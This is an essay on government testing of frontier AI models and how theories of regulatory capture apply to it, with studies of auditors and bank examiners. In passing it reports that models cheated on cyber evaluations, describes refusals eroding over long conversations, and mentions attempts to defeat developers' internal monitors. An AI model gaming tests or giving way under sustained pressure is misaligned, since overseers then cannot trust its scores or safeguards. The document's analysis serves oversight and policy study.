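# Government testing of frontier AI models as a source of expertise for regulators

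## Government testing of AI models and the path from a test to a rule

Public bodies test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. The developers, meaning the companies that train and release these models, mostly take part by agreement, and much of the testing happens before a model is released to the public.

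Governments want testing to help them regulate AI models, as well as to find faults they can report to developers. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a British minister said the state would first build "capability in the public sector, not least through the AI Security Institute" and then use it to regulate quickly where things go wrong. This is plausible, since an official who has watched a model break into a computer should be able to write a better rule about it than one who has only read the developer's account. But the official was able to watch because the developer allowed it, and will want the same access to the next model.

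### What a test consists of

Frontier models answer questions in ordinary language and, with suitable software, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch some of what that training misses. A government test therefore tries to measure both what the model can do without those protections and how much effort it takes to get past them.

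In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute described its testing methods in detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The cheapest method is a set of questions, which specialists write along with a marking scheme. A second AI model marks the answers, and scores from human experts are used to check its marking. In an agent evaluation, staff give the model tools and a goal and let it work through many steps alone. The institute often uses capture-the-flag exercises, a format from computer security in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, human experts work with the model directly, either to take it through the stages of a particular crime or to see how far it gets with an open-ended goal such as "make a lot of money". An uplift study compares people who do a task with the model's help with people who do it using existing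 tools such as internet search, and the difference in their results measures the model's contribution.

Uplift studies are slow, so the institute arranged its methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days. A worrying result leads to a week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability leads to several weeks of full red teaming. The institute called this an ideal it had not yet reached, and it did not think the science was mature enough to certify any model as safe.

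Interpreting the results also takes skill. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers failed to draw out the ability with better prompts, tools or extra training. A high score can also mislead, because a model that cheats can score well without showing the skill. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Staff who run the tests themselves have a chance of noticing cheating, which cannot be detected from the final score alone.

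Test findings can be quite compact. For instance, the institute found that two recent open-weight models (models whose developers publish the files needed to run them) performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Anyone drafting a rule about closed models can use that gap as a rough estimate of how long it will be before a similar ability is free to download.

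### Testing, inspection and data review

Agencies in older industries learn about products in several ways, and the evidence about those agencies often doesn't distinguish between them. An agency that regulates cars, for example, can test a product by buying a car and driving it into a wall, inspect a firm by sending an officer to look at the factory's welding and maintenance log, or review data by reading the manufacturer's own crash results.

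Each method has a different weakness. A tester makes the measurement but may have to trust the firm that the sample matches what it sells. An inspector sees how people work, but gets to know them over repeated visits and may find it harder to report their violations. A reviewer of data, however thorough, sees only the experiments the firm chose to run. So if inspectors are found to be lenient with factories they know well, that finding applies to AI only to the extent that model testers also rely on people they know at the firm.

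Government testing of AI models combines product testing with data review and inspection to some degree. The AI Security Institute said it needs, among other things, regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best and the company's internal results, which help it calibrate its own. In 2026 it also described its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies run internally, which is closer to inspection. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists demanding documents and obtaining a model for evaluation as separate powers in EU law.

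### Testing institutes and regulators

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce binding rules. A testing institute is a government body that can examine a model and report what it finds, but cannot write a rule or block a release. Britain and the United States have testing institutes, while the European Union has a regulator.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In a ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) gave it its present name and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, when the prime minister broke up the science department in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Before the move, AISI reported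 having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. By October 2025 it had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the AI minister, Narayan (2025). AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that "AISI is not a regulator".

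Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, dates from the same month, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The centre works through voluntary agreements and helps industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI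 National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The centre had no statute of its own at that point. A House committee advanced a bill to provide one the following month, as the headline of Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) indicates.

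The European Commission set up the EU AI Office within its own administration in 2024 to oversee the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Developers' duties under that part began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand access to a model on the Commission's behalf.

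Different bodies hold the technical skill to test AI models and the legal power to regulate them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found it disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The EU AI Office has legal power but may lack the capacity to use it. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

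### Four steps from a test to a rule

A rule is a binding legal requirement. Guidance, technical standards and voluntary codes can shape what developers do, but a developer can usually ignore them without breaking the law. Before a test can change a rule, four things have to happen in order:

1. The agency gets access to the model.
2. Its staff learn something that they could not have learned from the developer's own reports.
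3. The finding reaches whoever writes the rule, unaltered.
4. The rule differs from what it would otherwise have been.

In an invented example, a developer about to release a model reports, based on single-question tests, that it refuses 98% of requests for help with breaking into computers. A regulator is drafting a rule that would require every developer to run the same kind of test before release. Staff at a testing institute try long conversations and find that after thirty exchanges the model refuses only 60% of the time. They tell the regulator, who adds long conversations to the tests the rule requires.

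This process can go wrong. The developer might give the institute only five days with the model, which is enough time for automated questions but not for slower tests. Or the institute might get all the time it wants but spend it repeating the single-question test. Its result of 98% would be a fair check on the developer's honesty but would give the regulator no information it could use.

Even if staff find the 60% figure, it may not reach the regulator. The developer may ask them to leave it out as commercially sensitive, and a ministry press office may reduce the remaining findings to a phrase about room for improvement, which is all the regulator sees. A regulator who hears everything may still write the same rule as before, because the governing statute mentions only single questions. Or the regulator may write the better rule, but because university researchers published the same weakness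 a month earlier and the draft was already going to cover long conversations.

A finding can also do some good without becoming a rule. The institute tells the developer, the developer repairs the model, and the public gets a safer product. But another developer, whose model nobody tested, can still release one with the same fault. British practice leans towards this route. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), findings inform policy decisions in general, but are used day to day in dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. The factsheet lists regulators separately, as bodies that respond to how people use AI in particular settings. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) favoured regulating the great majority of AI systems where people put them to use, while AISI builds evidence to inform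 government decisions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. There is no obvious rule that could incorporate a finding about a model itself, before any hospital or bank has put it to use.

In Washington, it is even harder to see what rules the tests could lead to. When Lutnick introduced CAISI in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST's list of the centre's tasks includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

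Strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of success, independent of the others, only about one test in four would change a rule (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The steps are unlikely to be independent, because a developer who dislikes an institute's questions can both cut short its access and dispute the wording of its report. The change in the rule is also the hardest step to observe, because it requires comparing the actual rule with the one that would have been written without the test.

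### Capacity, independence and access

Capacity is the staff, skill, equipment and information that let an agency judge a product for itself. Independence is the ability to choose what to test, reach a finding and report it without the consent of the developer or politicians. In the invented case, the testers needed capacity to think of trying long conversations and would have needed independence to keep the 60% figure in the report.

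Access to a model is either voluntary, meaning the developer grants it by agreement and can withdraw it, or statutory, meaning a public body can demand it by law. AISI and CAISI have voluntary access.

People learn to test frontier models by testing them, and before release only the developer can supply a closed model. In 2024 the AI Security Institute asked for a version of each model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further, and time with the company's own experts. Each would be a favour from the developer, so a tester who hopes for the next model has a reason to be agreeable about this one, even without a bribe or threat. If that agreeableness affects the findings, it becomes a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry's interests over the public's. The institute saw no contradiction in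 basing the legitimacy of outside testing on independence and the absence of conflicts of interest while recommending, in the same list, "acting as a constructive partner to frontier AI developers". A tester may be able to do both, but the two aims are in tension whenever a finding is unwelcome.

Open-weight models avoid part of the problem, because an agency can download them like anyone else. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its open release in June 2026. However, an agency that waits for the release can start testing only when everyone else can use the model, and regulators cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

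Foreign governments, as well as developers, can interrupt AISI's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access was restored after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated British regulator that can compel access. Narayan, the AI minister, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

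A statute would help most with getting the model itself to testers. It would help less with the conversations with engineers, because a law can require a company to answer questions but not to volunteer what the tester did not know to ask. A British statute would face a further obstacle because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described those firms as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

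## What theories of regulatory capture predict

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have spent half a century explaining why agencies end up siding with the industries they oversee. They wrote mostly about railways, airlines, electricity companies and banks, so applying their theories to AI testing takes some inference. Some blame politics, others officials' ignorance, and others officials' closeness to industry. In-house testing should make officials less ignorant, but it doesn't change the politics and may bring them closer to industry.

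### Stigler on who wins regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. The state can pay a firm subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and enforce a fixed price, which no private ally can do.

Voters allow this because each favour costs any one voter very little. Stigler put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year, but no single driver lost enough to make it worth studying the policy, let alone fighting it. The oil companies gained enough to repay a politician with votes and money. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake.

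Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set lower weight limits for lorries where railways relied on short hauls, for which lorries competed hardest. But when Stigler tried to explain when states began licensing barbers, dentists and other occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. He also suggested that concentrated industries can spend more on winning favourable laws, but offered this only as a plausible conjecture.

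Frontier AI fits the conjecture well, since a handful of companies build the models and almost everyone else bears the risk. If Stigler was right, testing will not help much. In his account, officials favour the industry because the politicians they answer to want them to, and a better-informed official can do so more skilfully. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to the commissioners who regulated the railways. Reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners on some basis other than their services to the railways.

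Testing could even do harm by keeping small developers out of the market. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. If a rule requires months of expensive tests before release, the largest developers can pay for them, but a small rival may not be able to. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, took a softer view. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) illustrates it with the requirement that companies prove new drugs are safe and effective, which may benefit the public on balance while still favouring large firms that can absorb the cost. So a testing requirement that helps the leading AI developers is not necessarily bad.

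### Laffont and Tirole on hiding evidence

Stigler treated the government more or less as a single seller of favours. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, journal article 1991) treats the legislature and the agency separately. Its model has a firm, an agency that investigates the firm, and a Congress that sets the terms on which the firm operates. Congress wants to serve the public but has neither the time nor the skill to investigate, so it relies on the agency's report.

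The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. If its costs are low, it can pose as a high-cost firm, put in less effort, and keep the difference as profit. The agency investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of the true costs. It can then report the proof or pretend to have found nothing. If it finds nothing, it has to say so, because it cannot forge proof.

Call the profit that the firm would lose if the proof came out its stake, R. The firm will spend up to R to keep the agency quiet. Outright bribes are rare, and Laffont and Tirole listed subtler payments: the hope of a later job in the industry, friendship, an absence of public criticism, and help from politicians whom the industry supports. These favours usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the official, who might prefer cash, fear prosecution or have a conscience. If a fraction k of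 each dollar's value gets through, the most the firm can offer is worth kR to the agency. To keep the agency honest, Congress must make an honest report worth at least that much more than silence:

reward for honesty ≥ k × R

In the paper's notation, the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give an official one dollar's worth of benefit, so k = 1/(1 + λ).

In a simplified example, a developer would lose 100 units (R) if a testing institute reported that its new model's safeguards fail. If k is 0.3, the developer can offer the testers favours worth up to 30 to them, so reporting the failure must bring them at least 30 in promotion, reputation or budget. If the model becomes twice as valuable and R rises to 200, the reward must rise to 60. The example assumes a single finding and that everyone knows R and k, though in practice nobody does.

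Better tests make the problem larger because they give testers more failures to hide. If crude tests expose a serious failure in one model out of ten, the government needs to pay the reward of 30 once in ten tests, or 3 per test on average. If better tests expose failures in four models out of ten, the average rises to 12. If a government improves its tests without improving the rewards for reporting failures, testers will suppress more of what they find.

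In this model the agency is still worth having as long as k is below 1, because Congress can spend less than the firm would otherwise keep, for example 30 to stop it from keeping 100. The agency is tempted to hide only findings that hurt the firm, since the firm has no reason to pay for silence about a good result. So a favourable report from an institute that depends on developers is less informative than an unfavourable one, because the institute might have reported "nothing found" even if it had found a problem.

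In the model, Congress can also shrink the stake by offering high-cost firms weaker incentives to cut costs, which leaves a low-cost firm less to gain by posing as a high-cost one. This causes some inefficiency, and the firm ends up with less profit than if it could not influence the agency at all. The equivalent for AI might be a rule under which a failed test leads to repairs and a retest. If a failed test could lead to an outright ban on the model, the stake would be much larger, and so would the pressure on the testers.

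Laffont and Tirole do not include access to the next model in their list of favours, but it could work as one. It may even be more efficient than any favour they considered, since a developer can give up little by lending a model that is worth a great deal to the institute. Then k, the value to the testers of each unit the developer gives up, could exceed 1. At k = 1.5, a developer with 100 at stake could offer the testers something worth 150, and the government would have to pay more than the developer stood to lose to keep them honest. Statutory access would help because the developer could no longer offer access as a favour.

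Laffont and Tirole's model fits AI testing less well in its treatment of evidence. It assumes "hard" information, which *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) describes as verifiable but possible to hide. That paper argues that softer information matters too. A recording of an AI model completing a cyberattack is hard evidence, but a report that testers could not get the AI model to attack anything is softer, because it depends on how hard they tried. Laffont and Tirole took the agency's effort as given, but an agreeable tester could avoid finding bad news by stopping early, and would then have nothing to hide.

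Opposing interest groups can both benefit when an agency hides information from Congress, so adding a second group doesn't necessarily balance the first. Laffont and Tirole considered a polluting factory whose neighbors want it to produce less. The factory gains if the agency hides proof that the factory's costs are low, while the neighbors gain if it hides proof that those costs are high. This is because a high-cost factory produces less when Congress is unsure of its costs than when Congress knows them. Something similar could happen with AI if a security service wanted to keep a model's abilities secret while the developer wanted to avoid alarming its customers.

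### When only the industry understands the product

Laffont and Tirole assumed that the agency can investigate for itself. The political scientist Nolan McCarty studied the case where it can't. He wrote in a blog post, *New Working Paper* (2011), that where policymaking is complex, policy will tend to favour the regulated industry.

McCarty's later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), models a legislature deciding whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the results move towards what the firm wants, even without bribery or friendship.

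Even a public-spirited agency will accept a firm's proposed rule if it understands the product so poorly that its own rule would probably do more harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rules fall on a scale of strictness where the firm would like 0 and 10 is best for the public. Suppose also that the harm from a rule is the square of its distance from 10, so that large mistakes count for much more than small ones. If the agency adopts the firm's proposal, the harm is 10² = 100. If it writes its own rule without understanding the product, it aims at 10 but typically misses by 12 in either direction, and the harm is 12² = 144.

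The legislature can anticipate this. If the firm would choose 0 without any rule, a rule based on the firm's information changes nothing, and the public still pays for the agency, so the legislature may do better with no rule. An absence of AI rules could therefore result from the government's ignorance as easily as from the industry's political strength.

This is the best theoretical case for government testing. If testing cuts the agency's typical miss from 12 to 7, the harm from its own rule falls to 49, and it no longer needs the firm's proposal. But this improvement depends on the agency learning independently, and staff who mostly rerun a developer's tests and ask its engineers what the results mean are still learning from the firm.

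McCarty also found that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency disagrees with it, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. A developer in this position might study its models' dangerous abilities less thoroughly, or share less of what it finds, if it expected each discovery to become a new requirement. Regulators would then get worse information from the company even as their own tests improved.

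McCarty's chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) describes the debate after the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks or restrict what they could sell, while opponents of intervention wanted at most to end taxpayer bailouts of failed firms. The Dodd-Frank Act took a middle course that kept the basic structure of finance and gave regulators more capacity and power to monitor it. Government testing of AI models is a similar middle course, but it adds capacity without most of the power that Dodd-Frank gave regulators.

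Officials can also lose control when they have too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner named this problem "information capture" in 2010. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as regulated parties using the volume and technical complexity of what they submit to gain control over decisions. A regulator with only two specialists to read 5,000 pages may end up relying on the company's own summary.

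Regulators' pride can make capture worse. In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel modelled banks that look for arguments against stricter regulation. A sophisticated bank can produce an argument that the regulator does not understand, and the regulator approves a weak bank to avoid admitting its confusion.

Testing should help with both problems. Staff who have run a test know which of the 5,000 pages matter, and they can check a clever argument against a measurement. But testing agreements also bring in more documents from developers, so an agency that signs agreements faster than it hires testers could have more to read without being any better at judging it.

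### Cultural capture

In 2014, the legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials who understand an industry well come to share its outlook. This can happen in three ways: officials may identify with people in the industry, regard them as having higher status, or belong to the same social circles. They then find an argument more convincing because of who makes it.

People worried about regulatory capture long before it had that name. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to get the new railway commission abolished. Olney wrote that as the commission aged, it would be more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book that contains Kwak's chapter, point out that scholars have often quoted this letter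 as proof of capture, although it contains only a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome.

Kwak's theory, unlike McCarty's, suggests that testing AI models could increase the industry's influence on regulators. A government that wants to test frontier models needs people with much the same training as the developers' staff. These testers will read the same papers, and may have worked at the same companies or hope to. They also talk regularly with the engineers whose models they examine. Even if this influence doesn't change the test scores, it could affect which dangers testers think are worth testing for, or whether they treat a 60% refusal rate as a failure or as normal for the industry.

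However, an agency can try to gain technical skill with less industry contact. It could rotate staff between developers, or have people outside the team review its conclusions. Kwak also did not think cultural capture was permanent, and later explained in ProMarket why it had become less prevalent. Researchers have measured how much repeated contact changes inspectors' behaviour.

### Why officials would bother to learn

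All of this assumes that officials will do the work of becoming experts. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why they would, when expertise about a particular policy takes years to build and has little value elsewhere. They argued that officials who care about policy will invest in expertise if the legislature gives them discretion to use it, while those who do not care will not invest either way.

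Suppose that learning to test a new class of model takes an official 20 units of effort, and that seeing the right rule adopted is worth 50 units of effort to that official. If the test's finding has a 30% chance of influencing the rule, the expected benefit is 15 units and the effort isn't worthwhile. Above 40%, it is. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how a weak link between testers and rule-writers can damage the testing, because good people will stop trying or leave.

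On this reasoning, an institute that cannot write rules should struggle to build expertise. The UK AI Security Institute has built a large technical staff without that power, so discretion over rules cannot be all that attracts experts. Its staff choose what to study, work on models that few outsiders can see, and may persuade a developer to fix a fault. The theory may better predict which staff stay after several years in which their findings change no rules.

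In Gailmard and Patty's model, the officials who stay and gain expertise have strong views, so a legislature that grants discretion gets experts who will use it to pursue their own aims. These experts may be independent of the industry and still not be neutral.

### How to tell whether an agency is captured

An agency may agree with an industry because it has been captured or because the industry is right. Carpenter and Moss therefore set a demanding standard for showing capture. They define regulation as captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under their standard, anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could challenge, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately did something that could have caused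 much of the shift.

Suppose that, in the earlier hypothetical, the final rule still required only single-question tests, despite the 60% refusal rate in long conversations. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that testing long conversations would have served the public, that the regulator would otherwise have required it, and that the developer worked to prevent it. If the testers had left out the 60% figure because everyone in their field thought long conversations unimportant, the rule would be just as bad, but it would count as capture only if the industry had deliberately cultivated that opinion.

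Few cases meet this standard. Stigler cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start up since the board's creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation is probably the American example that comes closest to a full demonstration of capture, but even there they find it hard to prove the industry's intent and action. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but believe that false accusations are far more common.

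The legal scholar Sidney Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, preferred that observers presume an agency is captured if it consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies propose. This presumption is easier to apply, but it would count against an agency that tested the companies' proposals thoroughly and found them sound. If the agency ran the tests in-house, it would at least have evidence to rebut the presumption.

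Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. When capture is weak, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. When it is strong, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. A testing institute that softens its wording to please developers might still find faults that nobody else would, and a government should consider this before closing it.

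Carpenter and Moss argue that capture in recent decades has more often weakened rules than created barriers to entry, a pattern they call corrosive capture. For AI, Stigler's theory predicts testing requirements so expensive that they protect the leading developers, while corrosive capture would produce requirements so lenient that every developer passes.

### Giving a third party the same access

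*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes a remedy for capture called tripartism, which gives a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right to take the firm to court. The group is then in a position to notice if an official favours the firm.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, this could work because the developer might have to spend more to buy a group's silence than it would lose from exposure. If a campaign group would gain 40 in reputation by exposing the failed safeguards, and each 1 the developer spends is worth only 0.3 to the group (k = 0.3), the developer would have to spend about 133 to make silence equally attractive, which is more than the 100 it stands to lose. The government would not have to pay the group to reveal the failure. Laffont and Tirole note in a footnote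 that consumer groups may make the public better off by bringing in information and checking on the agency.

The third party can be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that a group that became too lenient could lose its place to a rival. This is harder with AI because equal access would mean giving outsiders a model with its safeguards switched off, along with instructions for misusing it. A government would probably limit the role to a few vetted organisations, which would make it easier for a developer to win over all of them.

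### Where the predictions differ

The theories differ on what would happen if a government hired many more skilled testers and changed nothing else. McCarty's and Wagner's arguments imply that rules would improve, especially on subjects that only developers had understood. Stigler's theory predicts that the rules would keep serving the leading companies. Under Laffont and Tirole's theory, testers would find more failures and hide more of them, unless they were also better rewarded for reporting them. A rule that developers opposed, and that officials could not have written without the government's own tests, would be evidence against Stigler's theory.

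If Gailmard and Patty are right, giving testers the power to block a release should encourage them to learn. It would also raise the developer's stake, R. If R rose from 100 to 300 while a right of access cut k from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward needed for honesty would stay at 30, and the new power would not make the testers easier to influence. If k fell only to 0.2, the reward would have to double to 60. The benefit of stronger powers therefore depends on how many favours the law still lets the developer grant.

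Kwak's and McCarty's theories differ most on rules that keep testers at a distance from company engineers. Kwak's implies that the testers would judge models more severely, while McCarty's implies that they would understand the models less well and might have to rely on the developer's written reports. Both could be true, in which case an agency would have to choose between testers who are too lenient and testers who miss problems.

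## Experiments and statistical studies of inspectors

Economists and management researchers have tested some of these predictions on factory and bank inspectors, but not on AI testers. Most of the inspectors examined firms rather than products, but like AI testers, they depended on those firms for fees, information or future jobs. Researchers can count how often inspectors report a problem and sometimes check whether the inspectors were right.

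An agency may send its toughest inspectors to its worst factories, so simply comparing strict and lenient inspectors can be misleading. The most convincing studies examine cases where a lottery, a calendar or an unrelated event determined how firms were inspected.

### Who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat makes its more polluting plants submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors could not have taken all the measurements.

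Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the board's help. Their two-year experiment randomly assigned 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a treatment group of 233 and a control group of 240. For each treated plant, the researchers chose an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

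Near the end of the second year, the engineers took repeat readings in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditor's figure with an independent one. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both sets of plants again. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, and a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.

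| | Control plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average pollution at the end (standard deviations from a common benchmark) | 0.08 | about −0.14 |
| Readings within the limit at the end | 57% | about 60% |

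Auditors in the control group were evidently making numbers up. They reported only 7% of particulate readings as above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the treated plants. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so they had lacked a reason to report it accurately at the control plants.

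Treated plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, mostly in wastewater and mostly at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings account for part of this, and capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the board's penalties. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those less than one and a half times over the limit.

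The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, though its timing wasn't randomized. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and could revoke the licence of an auditor who cheated. Control auditors worked under both rules and still reported falsely, so rotating auditors doesn't help much if the plant chooses each new one and nobody checks the work.

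These results fit Laffont and Tirole's theory that an honest report must be worth more to the inspector than silence. Random assignment reduced what a plant could offer, and the bonus increased what an auditor gained from honesty. A government testing institute does not take fees from developers, so the auditors are most comparable to the private companies that developers hire to test their models. But if an institute's access is voluntary, a developer can decide not to have it back, as a plant could with Gujarat's ordinary auditors.

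A government could copy the repeat readings by having a second team rerun a random fifth of an institute's tests on the same model. This would be easier for automated questions than for red teaming, where two skilled people may honestly get different results. Duflo and colleagues' experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that over a longer period the people doing the repeat readings might start to collude with the auditors.

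### State and federal examiners of the same bank

Gujarat's auditors were private businesses, but public officials examine American banks. A state agency and a federal one take turns examining state-chartered banks, on a schedule the banks can't choose. Each examiner rates the bank from 1 (the best) to 5.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave to the same banks. The sample was state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better between 1996 and 2010, examined every 12 or 18 months (American Banker, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*). Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits when a federal examiner was in charge.

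State examiners were probably missing or excusing real problems, rather than federal examiners simply being too harsh. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and Agarwal and colleagues found that leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe distress there later. The comparison of failure rates between states is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings within a bank, because states differ in many ways besides their examiners.

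In a 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the leniency partly to capture by the local industry and the characteristics of the staff. By 2013 they had changed their explanation to how much each regulator cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, which they took to include the hope of a later job at a bank.

A state examiner who is lenient with a bank because a downgrade might cut lending in the area is not captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the industry did nothing to cause the leniency. Similarly, if a government wants its own country's AI developers to do well, its testers might treat a borderline result leniently even if no developer had asked them to.

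When agencies take turns examining a bank, a lenient examiner's mistakes don't go unnoticed for long. But a bank that knows the schedule can put off dealing with its problems until the stricter examiner is due.

### A supervisory office that lost its staff

The rotation study compares two agencies that differ in pay, training and purpose, so it can't isolate the effect of having enough skilled people. An office move in 1983 came closer to isolating that effect. It affected savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers.

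Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned, employed the supervisors of thrifts in each region. Supervisors visited thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed the thrifts' boards to correct problems. Examiners, who worked for the federal board in Washington, checked the accounts for technical violations but could not demand corrections.

In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better flights. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Most of those who stayed were clerks or assistants. Two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 thrifts. The number of examinations fell by 28%, and many were shortened from several days to part of one. Supervision stayed weak for about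 two years.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure how thrifts behave under light supervision. They compared the change in the district's thrifts with the change in thrifts elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, if risky loans rose from 10% to 16% of assets in the district and from 8% to 9% elsewhere, the method would attribute five percentage points of the district's increase to the loss of supervision. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, as they had in the year before the move.

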